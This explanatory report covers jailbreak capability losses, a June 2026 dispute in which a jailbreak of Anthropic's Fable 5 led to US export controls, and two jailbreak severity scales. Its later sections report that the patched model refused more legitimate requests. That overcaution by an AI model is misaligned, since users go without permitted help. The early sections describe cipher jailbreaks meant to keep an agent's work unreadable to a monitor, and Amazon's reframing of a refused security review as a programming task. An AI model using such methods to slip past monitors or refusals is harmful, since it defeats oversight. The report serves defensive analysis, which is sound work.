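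Zhu and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks, five of which used ciphers, on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read, so the researchers told it to keep using the cipher throughout. Across the nine jailbreaks, the agent's score fell by an average of 40 percent. The loss ranged from under 2 percent for a very simple cipher to 76 percent for a jailbreak that used no cipher.

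A loss of 40 percent would be a real obstacle, but the experiment is preliminary. The agents reverted to plain text in a quarter to three quarters of their turns, so a monitor might have caught them anyway. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did much worse than it had on single questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to text that accompanied the attack and distracted the agent from its task. They expect a serious attacker to fix that problem.

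### What defenders can count on

Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming in a safety case that jailbreaking will degrade a model's answers, unless the developer has tested that particular model, jailbreak and task. This seems right, because a large average loss of ability doesn't help if one effective jailbreak causes almost none.

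Defenders can still benefit from the jailbreak tax. If monitoring forces attackers to disguise every step of a long task, they may have to accept worse work or risk getting caught. But defenders should not rely on the work being worse, since a better model or a better jailbreak could remove that limitation even if the safeguards stay the same.

Tests on harmless questions also don't directly measure how well a jailbroken model answers harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak which preserves accuracy on ordinary biology will preserve it on weapons questions too. But a model might comply with a harmful request and answer vaguely, or it might lack the dangerous knowledge because its developer filtered the training data. Picking the right option on a test is also easier than writing a complete procedure that works.

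Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers let researchers use versions of their models that don't refuse requests, so the researchers can measure how much ability jailbreaking removes on genuinely harmful tasks. Measuring this is most practical for hacking, where a program can check in a sealed environment whether an attack works, while checking a weapons protocol the same way would mean carrying it out.

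## The Fable 5 suspension and the scales for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for more than two weeks and made the capabilities of jailbroken models an urgent question for the US government.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing program. A week before the release, a presidential order had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several people said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first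 test.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that they gave the model software with known flaws. The model refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary programming, and its answers revealed the flaws. The researchers turned those answers into test scripts by hand. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test or when it first told Anthropic.

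The findings reached the Trump administration, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 Anthropic received an export-control order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a noncitizen inside the country also counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

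Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. A briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the extension unprecedented.

### What the government and Anthropic each claimed

David Sacks gave the administration's account on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted "reluctantly." Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

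Fox Business reported a stronger claim from other officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The article gives no example of what the companies got the model to do.

The government also worried about who might use the models. In a letter obtained by Reuters and summarized in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick raised the concern that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Outsiders had already gained access to the restricted model once, in April, using information from a data breach.

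Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said this kind of letter doesn't need approval from the other departments that review license applications.

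Anthropic disputed much of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same evening, said the letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in the first call the company was only asked to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when the two sides discussed the jailbreak.

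The only evidence on whether Amodei refused is the two sides' conflicting accounts, but there is better evidence on what the jailbreak could do. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a former government adviser, reviewed Amazon's report. She agreed that the method was easy but regarded the work it unlocked as essential to defenders. Like Stamos, she described a method that didn't unlock the complete attacks that set Mythos apart. Anthropic had asked for her review, so she wasn't wholly independent, but she had at least read the report and described its contents. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic on what the jailbreak could do, unless the other five companies found something that officials have not described.

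The government still had reason to worry, because an easy way past one of Fable 5's guardrails is some evidence that the others are weak too. Amodei himself warned in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death," according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, though he was talking about much more dangerous help than this.

### The patch and the return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress," according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control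 term for a product reaching people who aren't supposed to have it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organizations.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained the new classifier. The company reported the figure of over 99 percent for the Amazon technique but didn't publish the number of attempts behind it or any results for reworded versions. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says CAISI verified the 99 percent figure too, but Anthropic didn't claim this in its announcement.

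Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been half right, because Anthropic blocked the reported method but the fix made Fable 5 refuse more legitimate requests. Users had been complaining since launch that the model was too strict. The Resilient Cyber writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

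Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These are Anthropic's own results, and it wanted its models back on sale. But the open letter that Stamos organized makes a similar claim about several of the same models, and its signers include people who work at Google and Nvidia.

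If the comparison is right, the patch denied attackers almost no help they couldn't get elsewhere. They could use another company's model, which is the substitution problem again. They might even get the help from Anthropic, because Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, is one of the models that found the same flaws.

The patch could still be worthwhile if someone might have developed the technique far enough to reach abilities that only Mythos has, though nobody has publicly shown that this was possible. The patch also causes extra refusals for people who are just trying to repair their software. Whether it is worth those refusals depends mainly on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, which two rating scales now try to measure.

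### How the scales work

Anthropic outlined its scale when it announced Fable 5's return and published a fuller draft in July, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

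The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports that the Forum will take comments until December 21, and Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then. Both scales cover only hacking, so they don't apply to jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

Each has four axes, and they match closely:

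| What the axis rates | CJS, low end | CJS, high end | Forum, 0 points | Forum, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do it | Expert-level work, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools | Attacks comparable to those of the model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
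| Ease of use | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Needs constant expert steering | A novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find | Heavy token spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

On the CJS scale, a reviewer first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the reviewer adds the scores from all four axes, and the total sets a provisional level. The reviewer may raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, the developer has no quick way to mitigate the jailbreak, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined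 with another.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores suits a scale like that, because it amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities:

$$\log(\text{severity} \times \text{likelihood}) = \log(\text{severity}) + \log(\text{likelihood})$$

The formula is undefined when the severity is zero, since zero has no logarithm. That is a good reason to use a separate rule for jailbreaks that add nothing, however easy they are to find.

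The Forum groups its axes in the same way. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. It adds severity and likelihood to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and maximum rating, so the other three axes can only move the rating between those limits.

As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's scale for capability gain uses two different baselines. A score of zero compares the jailbroken model with other tools, while a three compares it with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model could therefore fit either score, because the result matches the model without safeguards but is no better than what attackers already have. Given the framework's purpose, zero is presumably the right score, though a final version should make that explicit.

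### Where the attacker's effort counts

The last two axes, ease of discovery and ease of use, give higher scores to jailbreaks that take less effort. They correspond roughly to the effort of finding a jailbreak and the effort of using it each time, including the skill required. On the CJS scale, the reviewer rates ease of use as if the attacker already had the recipe, which avoids counting the search twice.

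A single score for discovery has to cover attackers with very different budgets. A $14,200 search might be a major expense for a hobbyist, but it would be a minor one for a successful ransomware gang.

A jailbreak that is kept secret can also look safer than it is. A low score for discovery makes sense if a trusted researcher finds the method and tells only the developer. But if a criminal finds it and tells nobody, the difficulty of finding it again doesn't protect anyone from that criminal. A developer that knows about the method usually can't tell whether someone else found it first.

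### Two hypothetical jailbreaks

Consider two invented cases. The first is a prompt on a public forum that gets a model to help with many kinds of hacking, but only in ways that free tools already do. The second is a private method that took a well-equipped team weeks to find. It unlocks everything a leading model can do in hacking, and using it takes a little practice. The Forum's axes might give these scores:

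| Case | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that adds nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Private method for a whole domain | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The same method after someone publishes it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Adding the scores would rank the useless public prompt above the dangerous private method. The ceiling keeps the prompt at the lowest rating, and the floor stops the method from being rated low just because it was hard to find. The accuracy of the final rating therefore depends almost entirely on the first score.

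The CJS scale gives the same order. The public prompt is rated CJS-0 on its capability gain score alone. The private method would get the maximum score for capability gain and a high score for breadth, so it would probably be in one of the upper levels. Its discovery score would be zero if a trusted reporter kept it confidential. Otherwise the score would probably be a little higher, since the search took weeks rather than months.

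A rating can go out of date overnight. In the last row, publication adds three points although neither the method nor the model has changed. A developer that rated the method as non-urgent because it was obscure would then have to rush out a patch, so it would be safer to start on the patch while the method is still private.

### Rating the Amazon jailbreak

The CJS scale narrows the argument over Fable 5 to the size of the capability gain, which somebody could measure by testing. Nobody disputes that the method was easy to use, and after June 15 anyone could read about it in Fortune. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the capability gain was zero and the rating is CJS-0. If Amazon and the other companies unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, the gain was at or near the maximum, and a jailbreak that was also broad, easy and public would surely be rated critical, at the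 opposite end of the scale.

The exploit demonstration complicates Anthropic's position. The company sorts hacking requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It rates finding flaws as low-risk when other models can find them too, and it allows some of this work. But it rates exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So Fable 5 appears to have done something Anthropic meant to prevent, even if every other model would have done it too, and a scale based on capability gain won't record that failure.

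It's also unclear how Moussouris's view that the problem had no real fix would affect a CJS rating. Lack of a quick mitigation is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a rating. But a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the draft doesn't make clear whether a reviewer can still raise the rating after that.

### Who judges capability gain

To score capability gain, a reviewer has to choose a baseline, meaning what the attacker could have used instead. A year before it released its scale, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that choosing a baseline "remains an open question."

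One difficulty is whether to count other jailbroken models as existing tools. If the cheap universal jailbreaks for hacking that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 count, a jailbreak of a better-protected model with similar abilities scores close to zero. One company's weak safeguards would then make every other company's failures look less serious. If those jailbreaks don't count, the scale leaves out help that attackers can easily get. The Forum accepts black-market services as part of the baseline, so excluding jailbroken models would be hard to justify.

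An older scoring system treats this in nearly the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a technique more points the more companies it affects:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,Q)$$

Here *V* is the share of companies whose models the technique beats, *M* is the share of models it beats, *R* is the share of subjects it works in, and *Q* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it beats seven of ten models, from three of five companies, and works in two of three subjects with an average quality of 80 percent. If it beat every model from every company, the score would rise to 8.4. On a capability-gain scale, the fact that every company's models give similar help would be a reason to lower the score.

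0DIN's score helps someone decide how many companies to warn, while capability gain helps a developer decide how urgently to patch its own model. A low capability gain is not a good reason to avoid telling other companies about a jailbreak.

The gain also depends on what the model can reach. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's live computer systems than on a customer-service chatbot. The four axes don't include this setting. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the article cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

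### Ratings that fall as other models improve

A jailbreak's ratings on both scales fall as attackers' other tools improve. AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap doesn't widen, a jailbreak with a high capability gain in January could have a very low one by the end of summer.

That is reasonable for deciding what to patch first, because patching one model achieves less when others offer the same help. But a score may fall because criminals can now get that help from a model that nobody can patch. A government that watched only the ratings could conclude that jailbreaks were becoming less serious just as the abilities they unlock were spreading.

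Small steps can also hide a large change. Suppose each new model, when jailbroken, is 20 percent better at hacking than anything else attackers can use, and that reviewers consider 20 percent a minor gain. After five rounds in which the rest of the market catches up each time, attackers have tools about 2.5 times as good as when they started:

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.5$$

No jailbreak along the way would have received a high score for capability gain. Reviewers could track the danger over time by also rating each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026. They could still use the capability gain score to decide what to patch.

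The baseline can also fall. If every other company strengthened its safeguards, or a government took some models off the market, an old jailbreak on a remaining model would add more relative to that baseline. So a developer can't permanently dismiss a jailbreak because it once scored zero.

### Developers as their own judges

The companies that wrote these scales also sell the models. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the Forum's six members. Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write it.

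Developers have knowledge needed to rate a jailbreak well. They can run their model without safeguards, see what a classifier missed and keep a dangerous method secret while they test it. But a low rating spares them embarrassment, an expensive patch and possibly an export ban, so they also have an incentive to rate jailbreaks too low. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level gives only limited protection, because a developer can choose a generous baseline that makes the provisional level low from the start.

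Companies already appeal to severity when a test goes badly. After FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that nobody should treat the results as a full assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks vary in severity. He is right that they vary, but universal jailbreaks for weapons and hacking aren't trivial. An outside severity rating would be more convincing than Google's assurance.

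Resilient Cyber recommends moving the scale to an independent standards group, preferably OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented there, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

Who scores a particular jailbreak may matter more than who owns the scale. An outside body such as CAISI or AISI could run the same test on several models and publish which ones it used as the baseline. Readers could then see why the score was high or low, even if the jailbreak stayed private. Anthropic has done part of this by naming the eight models in its comparison and promising to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing.

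The government would also have to explain the basis for its decisions. Kessler told Congress that the United States makes its own assessments of leading models, and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. If officials had published even a short summary of what the other five companies unlocked, outsiders could have judged whether Fable 5's jailbreak belonged at the bottom or top of the scale.
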